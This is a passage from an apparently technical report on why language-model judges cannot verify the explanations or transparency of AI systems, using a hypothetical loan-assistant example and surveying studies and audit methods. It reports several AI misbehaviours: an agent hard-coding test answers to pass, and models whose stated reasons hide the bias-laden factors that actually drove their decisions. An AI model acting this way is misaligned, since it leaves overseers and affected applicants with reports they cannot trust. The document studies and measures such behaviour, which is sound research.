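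The small model does less than a judge with a rubric. It works only in English and gives no reasons for its ratings. It also ignores a message's audience and purpose, so it would rate Sam's two messages the same. Like a trained faithfulness checker, it is best used as a first filter, with a staff member or a larger model on the shop's own machines checking what it flags.

If the shop has to use an outside judge, it can first replace identifying details with labels such as "[customer A's home address]". To decide whether the courier may have customer A's address, the judge needs the type of information, the person it concerns and the recipient, but not the address itself. However, the software that replaces these details will miss some of the unusual descriptions that made a judge necessary, and the shop will send those to the judge unmasked.

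## Why a judge cannot establish explainability or transparency

Like differential privacy, explainability and transparency depend on the process behind a text, which the text alone often can't reveal. A system is explainable if someone can give a true account of why it produced a particular output. It is transparent if the people it affects, or those responsible for it, can find out what it is, how its developers made it and how its operator uses it.

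Helmer and colleagues suggested that a judge's limited input is probably why so few judge metrics cover explainability and transparency. This conjecture is based on a catalogue, and the number of metrics is weak evidence of what judges can do. Privacy, for example, has fewer metrics than explainability, yet a judge with the right context can recognise many leaks. The catalogue also lists G-Eval and DAG as covering both explainability and transparency. If a bank asks G-Eval to rate the explainability of its loan assistant from 1 to 5, it will get a number, but whether that number means anything depends on what information the judge receives.

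### Two loan assistants with the same record

Suppose two banks use AI assistants to decide on loans. Dana applies to both for £15,000, and both assistants reply, "We can't offer you this loan because your income is too low for the amount." The first assistant refuses to lend this amount to anyone who earns less than £30,000. The second refuses everyone with Dana's postcode, whatever they earn.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
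| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Income of £24,000, postcode in Eastfield | The same |
| Reply | Refusal, with low income as the reason | The same |
| What decided the outcome | Income | Postcode |
| If Dana earned £40,000 | Approval | Refusal |
| If Dana lived elsewhere | Refusal | Approval |
| Is the stated reason true? | Yes | No |

The judge receives only the first two rows. Its score is a function of what it receives:

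score = J(instructions, input, context, answer, random seed)

The judge receives the same inputs for both banks, so it gives both the same score. If its output is partly random, two runs may differ, but any given score is as likely for one assistant as for the other. The explanation is true for the first bank and false for the second, so either verdict is wrong about one of them. On an equal mix of such cases, every judge averages 50% accuracy. A stronger model, a better rubric or a human expert reading the same record can't improve on that.

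*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let P(s) be what an evaluator perceives of a situation s, and let g be the function that computes its verdict from P(s). If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)), so the evaluator must give the same verdict on any two situations it can't tell apart. The proof treats the random seed as part of the input, so it also covers judges whose answers vary from run to run.

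Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, reached a similar result for companies that want to hide their reasons. They compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. For any single refusal, exactly half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden feature would also refuse that person, because every rule that refuses has an opposite that accepts. A dishonest company can therefore always find an innocent rule that fits the decision and present it as the reason.

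In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a club admits everyone under 60 but turns away older people who are in disguise. A 62-year-old in disguise is told only that his disguise is the problem. He would have to see a 49-year-old admitted in the same disguise to discover that age mattered. Le Merrer and Trédan assume deliberate deception, but the loan example does not depend on it. A language model could add "your income is too low" because refusals in its training text often gave that reason.

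The argument applies only when the records are identical. *Position* (2026) describes two coding agents whose programs pass the same tests, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. A judge can tell them apart by reading the code, but not from the test results alone.

### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation has fidelity if it names what actually caused the output, and it is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The two banks' explanations are equally plausible, but only the first has fidelity. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for fidelity, requiring an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. It also points out that logically correct steps may have nothing to do with the real causes.

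A judge can assess whether an explanation is plausible, which is useful when a bank wants its customers to understand a letter. But calling the result an explainability score is misleading, because a high score for a clear, sensible explanation has little more than face validity. Chehbouni and colleagues use this term for measurements that look plausible.

Even when an explanation contains a factual error, a judge can't establish whether it gives the real reason for the decision. Suppose Dana earned £90,000 and the assistant said it refused her loan because her income was too low. The assistant might have misread the figure as £9,000 and refused the loan for that reason, in which case the explanation would be a true account of a faulty decision. The judge would be right to flag the reply, but the error wouldn't show what caused the refusal.

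### What the judge learned in training

Helmer and colleagues allow one exception to their claim, for information in the judge's training data. That data may include the public documentation of a well-known model, and facts such as that lenders usually consider income or that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. Such information can help the judge suggest possible causes to investigate.

The judge can't separate the two banks, though, because it applies the same general knowledge to both. Suppose that 90 of 100 assistants that give low income as their reason really do decide on income. A judge that knows this and accepts every explanation will be right 90% of the time but miss all ten false ones.

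If the record names the bank's system, the judge's output might draw on specific information about that system from its training data. However, that information may be out of date, and the training data is unlikely to include the bank's private decision rules. Putting the relevant document in the judge's prompt would be safer, and people could check the document too.

### Disclosures in the text

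Some transparency duties are easy to check from a conversation. If a customer asks whether she is talking to a person, a judge can tell from the reply whether the chatbot says it is an AI. RealityTest, a benchmark published in June 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests this in five languages, in text and speech, using questions modelled on how real users probe an AI's identity.

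The claim that judges can't assess transparency is therefore too broad, and part of what Helmer and colleagues credit to G-Eval and DAG is justified. But a judge can more easily confirm that a statement is present than that it is true.

| Duty | What a judge can check | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell customers they are talking to an AI | Whether the reply contains this | Whether customers noticed it |
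| Give a reason for a refusal | Whether the reply contains a reason | Whether the reason caused the refusal |
| Explain how to appeal | Whether the reply gives a contact | Whether anyone reads the appeals |
| Describe the training data | Whether the documentation has a description | Whether it is complete and correct |

The judge's input must also include any notices shown outside the messages. A bank may display "You are chatting with an AI" at the top of its web page, and a judge that receives only the messages would wrongly report that the notice was missing.

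### Comparing many decisions

Seeing more than one decision can reveal a difference between the two assistants. If the second bank approves an application identical to Dana's except for the postcode, the postcode must have mattered. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a system that uses a forbidden feature always has at least one such pair of applications, though finding it may take a long search.

To estimate how many comparisons are needed to detect the effect of sensitive features on credit decisions, one study used 30 small neural networks trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. It replaced four sensitive features of real customers (employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) with those of other customers. Replacing all four changed the credit decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.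 By the study's calculation, someone who wants to be 99% sure of finding an existing effect needs 160 pairs of original and altered applications in the first case and 2,555 in the second. A simple calculation that treats the pairs as independent gives about 106 and 1,700. By either calculation, a customer with one refusal letter cannot detect the effect, and a company can limit how many applications a person submits.

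The pairs have to separate the effects of different inputs. If the bank's judge reads 1,000 ordinary refusals, it may find that many come from Eastfield, but people in Eastfield may also earn less. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates how many changes are needed for systems whose numerical output is a product of powers of their inputs. To determine how strongly such a system responds to each of three inputs, an evaluator has to make three independent changes. Making one change larger doesn't replace a missing one. Similarly, if a tester always changed Dana's income and postcode together, the results wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

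Comparing decisions is the most successful of these replies to the argument, but it succeeds because of the experiment, not the judge. Ordinary software can compare "approved" with "refused", though a judge is useful for sorting free-text answers before they are compared. Failing to find a revealing pair also doesn't prove that none exists.

### Logs and documentation

An evaluator can also give the judge more material. If a log shows that the second assistant refused Dana before it retrieved her income, the judge can tell the two banks apart, and there is good reason to doubt the explanation. But Mahran's theory implies that another record helps only if it distinguishes cases that the existing records don't. A log containing only "application received, refusal sent" would be the same for both banks. A policy document stating that the bank never uses postcodes would also be the same if both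 banks publish it, even if only one follows it.

The easiest log to get is often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but evaluators may not receive all of it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI's interface returned summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's could return either, but for some models it returned neither by default.

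Even complete reasoning is text generated by the system under test. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), three models were instructed to follow a source document but sometimes departed from it. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then overrode it. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly covered the document's structure and never mentioned an override. The failures looked alike in the final answers, and only Claude's reasoning gave any clue to the cause. A judge without the original instruction could easily have misclassified Claude's reasoning as responsible caution.

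Records of a model's internal computation could separate more systems, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, but the paper explicitly doesn't claim that current tools for reading those records are good enough. A judge also can't simply read the records, because they aren't text.

### Judges that don't mention what swayed them

Judges write explanations too, and an evaluator may rely on them to find out why an answer failed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations mention things that affected the verdict. Six models compared pairs of answers and gave a brief reason for each choice. 100 pairs came from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 came from LitBench, a collection of creative writing.

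Each answer carried an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". Other labels described the source of the text or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else. They measured how much more often a judge chose the first answer when it had one label than when it had the other.

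| Dataset | Average shift in verdicts | Explanations that mentioned the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELI5 | About 18% | 10% |
| LitBench | About 23% | 2% |

These averages hide large differences between judges and labels. The next table gives the results for two kinds of label on LitBench.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
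| GPT-4o | 16% | 0% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31% | 0% | 35% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29% | 5% | 74% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | 0% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14% | 0% | 46% | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured stories labelled as recent, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Anyone who read only the explanations would think it was judging the writing. On ELI5, labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18%, and its explanations never mentioned the labels either.

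Mentioning a label didn't show that it had affected the verdict, either. Ethnicity labels hardly changed the verdicts, yet on ELI5 Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%. Gender labels also had very little effect, and no judge mentioned them. An evaluator who searched the explanations for bias would have suspected ethnicity and missed most of the influence of dates.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The shifts are net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancelled out, and the share that changed may be higher. All six models are now old, and a one-sentence reason can hardly cover every influence. Preferring a newer answer to a scientific question can also be sensible, but an honest explanation should still have mentioned the date.

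### Whether written reasoning names its causes

Longer reasoning can have the same fault. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case similar to the loan example. It tested seven models on pairs of loan applications meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as acceptable in the other, and it never gave religion as a reason.

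Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Five of the seven models slightly favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and their responses usually did not state this. The two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

The language models in this study didn't have to infer causes from the text. One model suggested factors that might matter, and another produced the paired applications. The pairs then showed whether a factor changed decisions. A judge only had to say whether the visible reasoning cited that factor. On 100 examples labelled by people, the study's judge was right 84% of the time, and the best alternatives 90%. The two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, so the judges did about as well as one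 could expect.

The researchers also gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants. Their method detected 85% of these hidden preferences and correctly excluded every preference that the model stated openly. The method can still miss factors that nobody thinks to test. The edits may also change more than intended, although a check for this removed 42% of the candidate factors.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. In loan cases it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counted such remarks as disclosure, which may be too generous, because dismissing a factor doesn't disclose that it changed the decision.

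*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared a judge with a method that reads a model's internal activity. Three small open models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". The researchers also asked the same questions without the hint, to tell whether a model that chose A had changed its answer because of the hint or would have chosen A anyway. They kept only cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the prompt and the final answer didn't reveal which had happened.

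GPT-5-nano then read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. It was compared with probes, small programs trained to predict the same thing from the numbers inside the model. A probe that used the numbers from the end of the reasoning outperformed the judge for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. A probe that used the numbers from before the reasoning began did about as well as the judge, which had read all of the reasoning.

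A larger judge might have done better than GPT-5-nano. The probes also had the advantage of training on thousands of questions with this kind of hint. Even a successful probe doesn't fully explain a decision, since it may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use. Probes could often recover which option the hint named even when the model didn't choose it.

Access to a model's internals does not always help either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools, which try to describe a model's internal activity, made it easier to predict how its answers would change under new conditions. No predictor with such a tool beat one that was given only the transcript. The same study gives an example of a cause that neither the request nor the reasoning revealed. A model kept describing Woodrow Wilson as a peace-seeker against the user's explicit request.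 When the researchers substituted a fictional name, only 3 of 30 responses described the person that way.

### Disagreement over what counts as a false reason

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is false whenever it omits an influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be true to the model without naming a hint. A short account of a decision always leaves something out, and a model may repeat a hint but rely on other grounds. The definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires every important cause, so reasoning that omits a decisive hint fails. The stricter standard is the right one for Dana, because an explanation that discusses her income accurately but omits the postcode that decided her case doesn't help her challenge the refusal.

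The choice of judge also affects the results, even for the narrower question of whether reasoning acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic methods to the same reasoning texts. A judge based on a Sonnet model rated 69.7% of them as faithful to the model, while a combination of text patterns and a locally run model rated 82.6% as faithful. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the tested models in the same order, so these figures are better for comparing models than for measuring how honest any one model is.

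*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Existing measures of explanation fidelity test different things, and most change the input or the written steps and check whether the answer changes. They may miss computation that affects the answer but never appears in the text. It is also unclear whether a model has a single line of thought that an explanation could recover. The written steps may show only part of many processes that run at once.

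### Judges asked to detect false reasoning

Some studies ask judges to make the full decision. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,000 reasoning texts that four models wrote about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts decided whether each text reflected how the model had reached its answer, and they believed that over 300 did not. The study then compared two simple baselines and nine detection methods, including a judge that read the whole text.

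| Model that wrote the reasoning | Judge's F1 across the four subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68–0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65–0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51–0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42–0.55 |

The judge beat the other methods in most comparisons, but it did worst on Gemini, the most capable of the four models. Shen and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincing false reasoning. If so, this kind of check will become less reliable as models improve, unless the judges improve too.

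A more serious limitation is that the experts who assigned the labels couldn't observe the models' internal processes either, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an argument that seemed to start from its conclusion. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97) after they discussed difficult cases and discarded those they couldn't resolve. But experts can agree about a text and still be wrong about what caused it. If the collection included the two loan assistants' reasoning, and it matched word for word, consistent experts would give it the same label both times. A perfect F1 would mean the judge had learned to recognise what experts find suspicious.

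Shen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to compare these signs with evidence from inside the models. They also separate fidelity from correctness. Of 1,183 texts, 189 led to a wrong answer but seemed to show how the model actually got there, while 185 led to a right answer by reasoning that the experts didn't believe. A judge that looked for errors in individual steps usually did worse than one that assessed the whole text for fidelity, which suggests that judging fidelity and judging correctness call for different instructions.

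*C2-Faith* (2026) takes sound mathematical reasoning, replaces a step with one that doesn't follow or deletes steps, and asks judges to find the damage. The right answers are known because the errors were introduced deliberately. The study found that the best judge for one task wasn't necessarily the best for another. This is a good test of whether judges can follow an argument, but it doesn't show whether they can tell how a model reached its answer, because a model can give a complete and valid argument that it never used.

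A bank may report that the judge rated the explanations as clear and consistent with the applications, because human readers can check this against the same records. It may not report even a high score as confirmation that postcode played no part, since those records don't let readers check that claim.

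## What to measure instead for explainability and transparency

A bank can find out whether postcode affects its loan decisions by changing only the postcode on an application and resubmitting it. Reading refusal letters can't replace that experiment, but a language model judge can help with parts of it. Judges can also help answer other questions about how a system works and what its operator discloses, but reading the system's output can't replace checking these things directly.

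| Question | Main evidence | What a judge can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What caused the decision? | Repeated runs with one input changed | Sort replies by decision and stated reason |
| Where did the content come from? | Logs | Check whether a logged passage supports a claim |
| Did the company disclose what it must? | The text, the notices and company records | Answer yes/no questions about the text |
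| Do readers understand the explanation? | Tests with readers | Mark free-text answers against a key |

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a third bank doesn't know what its loan assistant relies on. The figures in this example are invented. The bank takes 200 applications from people in Eastfield and makes a copy of each, changing only the address to one in Westfield. It runs all 400 through the assistant in separate conversations, with the same model version, instructions and settings. A judge then records the decision and the stated reason in each reply.

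| | Westfield copy approved | Westfield copy refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eastfield original approved | 88 | 4 |
| Eastfield original refused | 27 | 81 |

Moving the applicants to Westfield raises approvals from 92 to 115, an increase of 11.5 percentage points. If the address made no difference, about half of the 31 changed decisions should switch to approval and half to denial. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 4 would then happen about once in 30,000 tests.

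The bank also reruns the 200 originals unchanged, and six decisions change, three in each direction. Some of the 31 changes are therefore probably random. The bank should repeat each changed pair several times before it tells a particular customer that it refused her loan because of her address.

Next, the bank compares the results with the stated reasons. Of the 27 refusals that became approvals, 25 gave low income as the reason and two gave a short credit history. None mentioned the address. Income was the same in both versions, so the letters left out a factor that decided the outcome. Income may still have mattered, perhaps because the assistant requires a higher income from people in Eastfield. To test this, the bank can raise the income in those 25 applications and keep the Eastfield address. If the assistant still refuses most of them, the stated reason is wrong as well as incomplete.

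*Vision* (2026), a paper on AI agents, expresses the effect of such changes as a single number:

Δ = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and f is the system's output. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, Δ is 31 ÷ 200 = 0.155 for the address and 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03 for the unchanged repeat. An explanation fails this test if a large change to the factor it names hardly affects the output.

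The changed applications have to be realistic. An Eastfield street with a Westfield postcode might trigger a fraud check, and an application that still names an Eastfield branch would let the assistant infer the area. The bank therefore has to change every detail that reveals where the applicant lives and keep the rest the same.

A test with 200 pairs can easily miss a rare effect. An effect as rare as that of sex and marital status in the German credit data would have about a 58% chance of changing none of the 200 decisions.

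The bank can ask the assistant what would have changed its decision, but the answer still needs to be tested. If the assistant tells Dana that £6,000 more income would have been enough, the bank can add £6,000 and run the application again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions, treats naming a realistic change that would lead to a different answer as a separate ability from giving sound reasons for the current one. A model may be good at either and poor at the other.

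### Using the explanation to make predictions

A good explanation should help someone predict what the system will do. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes giving an independent model only the explanation and asking it to reproduce the decision. Predicting the decision on a changed case is a harder test. Most readers told "your income is too low" would expect a refusal whatever the applicant's address, but that prediction would be wrong for the 27 applicants above.

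*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses five models as predictors and calls an explanation highly misleading when all five wrongly predict the system's behaviour on a changed input. It then looks for input features whose changes are associated with more of these failures. Overall, it finds that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This kind of test checks each prediction against the system's actual behaviour, so a judge doesn't have to decide whether the explanation is true.

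If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an evaluator can change the reasoning instead of the input. *RFEval* (2026) replaces the reasoning with an altered version and checks whether the answer follows it. It also checks whether the reasoning, the explanation and the answer take the same position. An evaluator could insert an argument that Dana's income is sufficient into the loan assistant's reasoning. If the assistant still refuses her, its written reasoning probably had little to do with the decision. If it approves her, the reasoning had some influence, but other causes may remain hidden. A company that rents its model may be unable to run this test, because many commercial interfaces don't let customers edit the reasoning.

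### Feature attribution

A loan application can have dozens of inputs, and testing all of them takes time. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to one output, which helps an evaluator decide what to test first. Three of the seven metrics that Helmer and colleagues added from the research literature are attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and LRP.

LIME makes many random variations of one application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to variations that resemble the original. The weights in the sum show which inputs mattered for applications close to the original.

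SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant's probability of approval is 0.60 for a typical applicant, 0.55 with Dana's income, 0.20 with her postcode and 0.10 with both. Her income lowers the probability by 0.05 if SHAP adds it first and by 0.10 if it adds it second, for an average of 0.075. Her postcode lowers it by 0.40 or 0.45, for an average of 0.425. The two averages add up to the whole drop of 0.50. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample of them.

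Both methods need a number to explain, such as the probability of approval, and a long letter doesn't provide an obvious one. An evaluator could explain each word separately, but a 500-word application and a 300-word letter would produce 150,000 weights. Each word in the letter also depends on the words the model has already written, so the weights for the application only partly explain it. Deleting random words from an application creates text that no customer would send, so the model's response to it may not be typical. These methods make more sense for the decision than for the letter.

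*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes CC-SHAP, which compares the attributions for an answer with those for its explanation. For example, a bank should worry if postcode has a large weight in a decision and almost none in the letter explaining it. But attribution is approximate, and *Vision* uses it only to find candidate causes, which then have to be confirmed by tests with changed inputs.

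### Access to the model's internals

LRP traces an output back through the model's layers, so it requires access to the model's internals. A bank that runs its own model could also use that access to experiment more directly, by suppressing the internal activity that seems to represent the applicant's area and checking whether the decision changes. This might show that the area influences the decision even when the model infers it from several clues that are hard to remove from the application.

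Some tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that these descriptions need an independent check that could prove them wrong and that the tool's training could not have adapted to. It cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output after the model's weights are randomised. Those methods can't be explaining anything about the model. Access to a model's internals allows evaluators to run more experiments, which they still need to do to test a description. If a tool reports that the model is considering an applicant's address, an evaluator should predict what will happen when that internal signal changes, then change it and check the prediction.

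### Logs and citations

Tracing the content of a reply to its sources depends mostly on good records. The software has to make them while it generates the reply, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the reply.

| Record | Question it can answer later |
| --- | --- |
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions | What did the operator tell the model to do? |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which policy text did the model receive? |
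| Tool calls and their results | Did the assistant look up the credit file? |
| Model version and settings | Do last month's test results still apply? |

Suppose a refusal letter quotes section 4.2 of the bank's lending policy. Ordinary code can check whether the log for that request contains section 4.2 and whether the quoted words appear in that section. A judge can then decide whether the passage supports the letter's claim, as in any faithfulness check. If the log doesn't contain the section, the assistant may have reproduced it from training or made it up.

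A correct citation shows that the model received the passage, but not that the passage influenced the decision. The bank can test for influence by removing the passage and running the application again.

For agents that take several steps, Helmer and colleagues describe checks on the whole sequence, including whether the agent used the right tools and inputs in the right order. Code can do much of this checking without a language model as judge.

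Evaluators should also keep records of their own work. LLM-FACETS, the browser-based evaluation tool by Lucas and colleagues, can export each score with the metric's settings and, for metrics that use a judge, the judge's written reasoning. These records let someone else check the evaluation, but they don't replace a log of the system under test.

### What token probabilities show

LLM-FACETS also colours each token of a reply by the probability the model gave it. The scale runs from dark green for 0.8 or above, through light green, yellow and orange in steps of 0.2, to red for anything below 0.2. Pointing at a token shows the most likely alternatives. The display only works with providers that return these probabilities, and Lucas and colleagues name OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI.

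They treat low probabilities as a sign of uncertainty and a higher risk of false statements. In one of their scenarios, an engineer finds several orange tokens in an unsupported phrase in a legal summary and takes them as confirmation that the model was unsure. This is a useful clue, but the probability measures the model's confidence in its next token, given the text so far, not its confidence that a statement is true.

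Colouring words by their probability can make a certain outcome look doubtful and a false explanation look reliable. If a model is equally likely to write "declined", "refused" or "rejected", each word has a probability of about 0.33 and appears orange, although the model is certain to report the same outcome. A stock phrase such as "because your income is too low" could be dark green throughout, even if the bank had decided by postcode.

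Averages can also hide a doubtful detail. Lucas and colleagues suggest summarising a reply by the mean logarithm of its token probabilities. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, a digit in the income limit, has 0.10, the mean corresponds to a probability of 0.76. The passage would be light green, even though the digit that matters to the customer is red. Lucas and colleagues checked that the tool calculates standard metrics such as BLEU correctly, but that isn't evidence that its colours identify false statements.

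Token probabilities are more informative in a paired test. If the assistant has to begin its reply with "approved" or "refused", the bank can compare the probability of "approved" for the two addresses. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 would show that the address had an effect, even if the assistant approved both applications.

### Legal duties as yes/no questions

Judges can help most with checking disclosures. In the European Union, the main disclosure duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The table follows the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but the questions and the ways to answer them are this report's suggestions.

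| Duty | Yes/no question | How to answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems must tell people from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Does the first screen or message say so? | A judge, if it also receives the notices on the page |
| Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way | Can software detect the mark? | A detection tool |
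| Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it | Does a notice mention it? | A judge for the notice, technical documents for whether the system does this |
| Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them | Is there a visible label? | A person or a judge that can read images, plus production records |
| Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control | Is there a label? | A judge for the label, editorial records for the exception |

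Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August had extra time to start marking their output, but Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this period ended on 2 December.

The marking duty is one thing a judge can't check by reading. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic expects its watermarked text to look the same to readers as any other text, and plans to offer a separate detection service.

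The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the start date for that group to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

A bank outside the EU can also fall under the EU AI Act if people in the EU use its assistant's output. If Dana lived there, the most useful provision for her would be Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the decision's main elements. Its start date was 2 August 2026, and the new regulation doesn't amend the article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start in December 2027, so it's unclear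 whether anyone can rely on it before then. A judge could check that a letter describes the system's role, but only something like the paired test could show whether the description is right.

### How well judges answer such questions

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested small models on yes/no questions based on the AI Act, data protection law and security guidance. The questions are part of GOVLLM, an open-source tool that monitors a system's replies for compliance while people use it. GOVLLM has four questions each on transparency, human oversight, data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection. The transparency questions are listed below, slightly reworded.

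| Question | Compliant answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reply pass off any claim as coming from a human or a human expert? | No |
| Does it admit limits or uncertainty that matter for the user's decision? | Yes |
| Does it separate facts from assumptions and estimates? | Yes |
| On health, legal or financial matters, does it suggest checking with a professional? | Yes |

In one test case, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The reply says it is, adds "I checked the drug interactions" and recommends a dose. Dussert marks the reply as failing all four questions.

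The validity score is the share of a judge's answers that match the expected ones:

validity = matching answers ÷ (cases × 4)

Dussert wrote 49 cases and had four models judge them, with the questions in three different orders. Ten of the cases are about transparency, and a judge that matches 30 of their 40 expected answers scores 75%.

| Judge | Transparency, original order | Transparency, reversed | Transparency, mixed | All criteria, average of three orders |
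| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 52.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 51.5% |

Transparency was the hardest criterion, with an average of 55.7%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Gemma seemed to judge transparency well, but its score fell by about 25 points when Dussert changed the order of the questions. Mistral wasn't affected by the order, but it was wrong about as often as it was right. Its written reasons usually matched its verdicts, so anyone checking only for consistency would have trusted it.

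When the judges had to answer "true" for compliant or "false" for a violation, they tended to err toward "true", sometimes even when their written reason correctly described a violation. Asking them to look for violations first reduced the problem. Five labelled examples per criterion raised overall agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the judges but made no real difference for Qwen.

Giving each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised the overall score to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. But Dussert chose the judges and measured the improvement on the same cases, so the true gain is probably smaller.

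Dussert estimates that, with so few cases, the margin of error for one criterion is about 30 points in either direction, so the ranking of the judges on transparency means little. Dussert also wrote the questions and expected answers alone, without checking them with legal experts. The models are very small because they had to run on a laptop to avoid sending data to another company, and larger models may well do better. Dussert describes the scores as statistical estimates that can't replace a legal audit.

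The wording of the questions is a separate problem. The four transparency questions mostly reward careful wording. None asks whether the reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a chatbot meets that duty. One of the prompt-injection questions asks whether the reply seems to repeat memorised training data, which a judge can't establish from the text. Before using a checklist like this, a bank should check whether the judge's input could contain the answer to each question. Where it couldn't, the bank should use documents, logs or experiments instead.

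### Testing explanations on readers

An explanation can be true and still useless to the person who receives it. Lucas and colleagues describe transparency as a relation between information and its audience. For example, an engineer may learn a lot from token probabilities that a compliance officer can't interpret.

In *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) report how people reacted to a judge's explanations of website privacy policies. Their browser tool, PRISMe, fetches the policy of the site a user is visiting. GPT-4o chooses the criteria, rates the policy on each from 1 to 5 and explains the ratings. The user sees a green, yellow or red smiley and can open the details or ask questions in a chat.

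Twenty-two people used PRISMe to look at the policies of PayPal and a German news site, compare four online bookshops, and then examine sites of their own choice. They found the explanations helpful but had several complaints. Some wanted to see the passage in the policy that justified a rating. Many explanations were generic and read much the same for good and bad ratings. The judge also used different criteria for similar policies, and the chat sometimes contradicted the ratings.

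Freiberger and colleagues divided the users into three groups. People with prior knowledge examined the ratings critically and wanted detailed explanations with clearly defined criteria. Interested beginners took their time and relied on the tool for guidance. The third group wanted only a quick summary. Freiberger and colleagues worry most about the last two groups, because a convincing explanation of a wrong rating is likely to mislead them. They suggest fixed criteria with definitions, quotations from the policy, and an indication of how much the rating varies when the judge repeats it.

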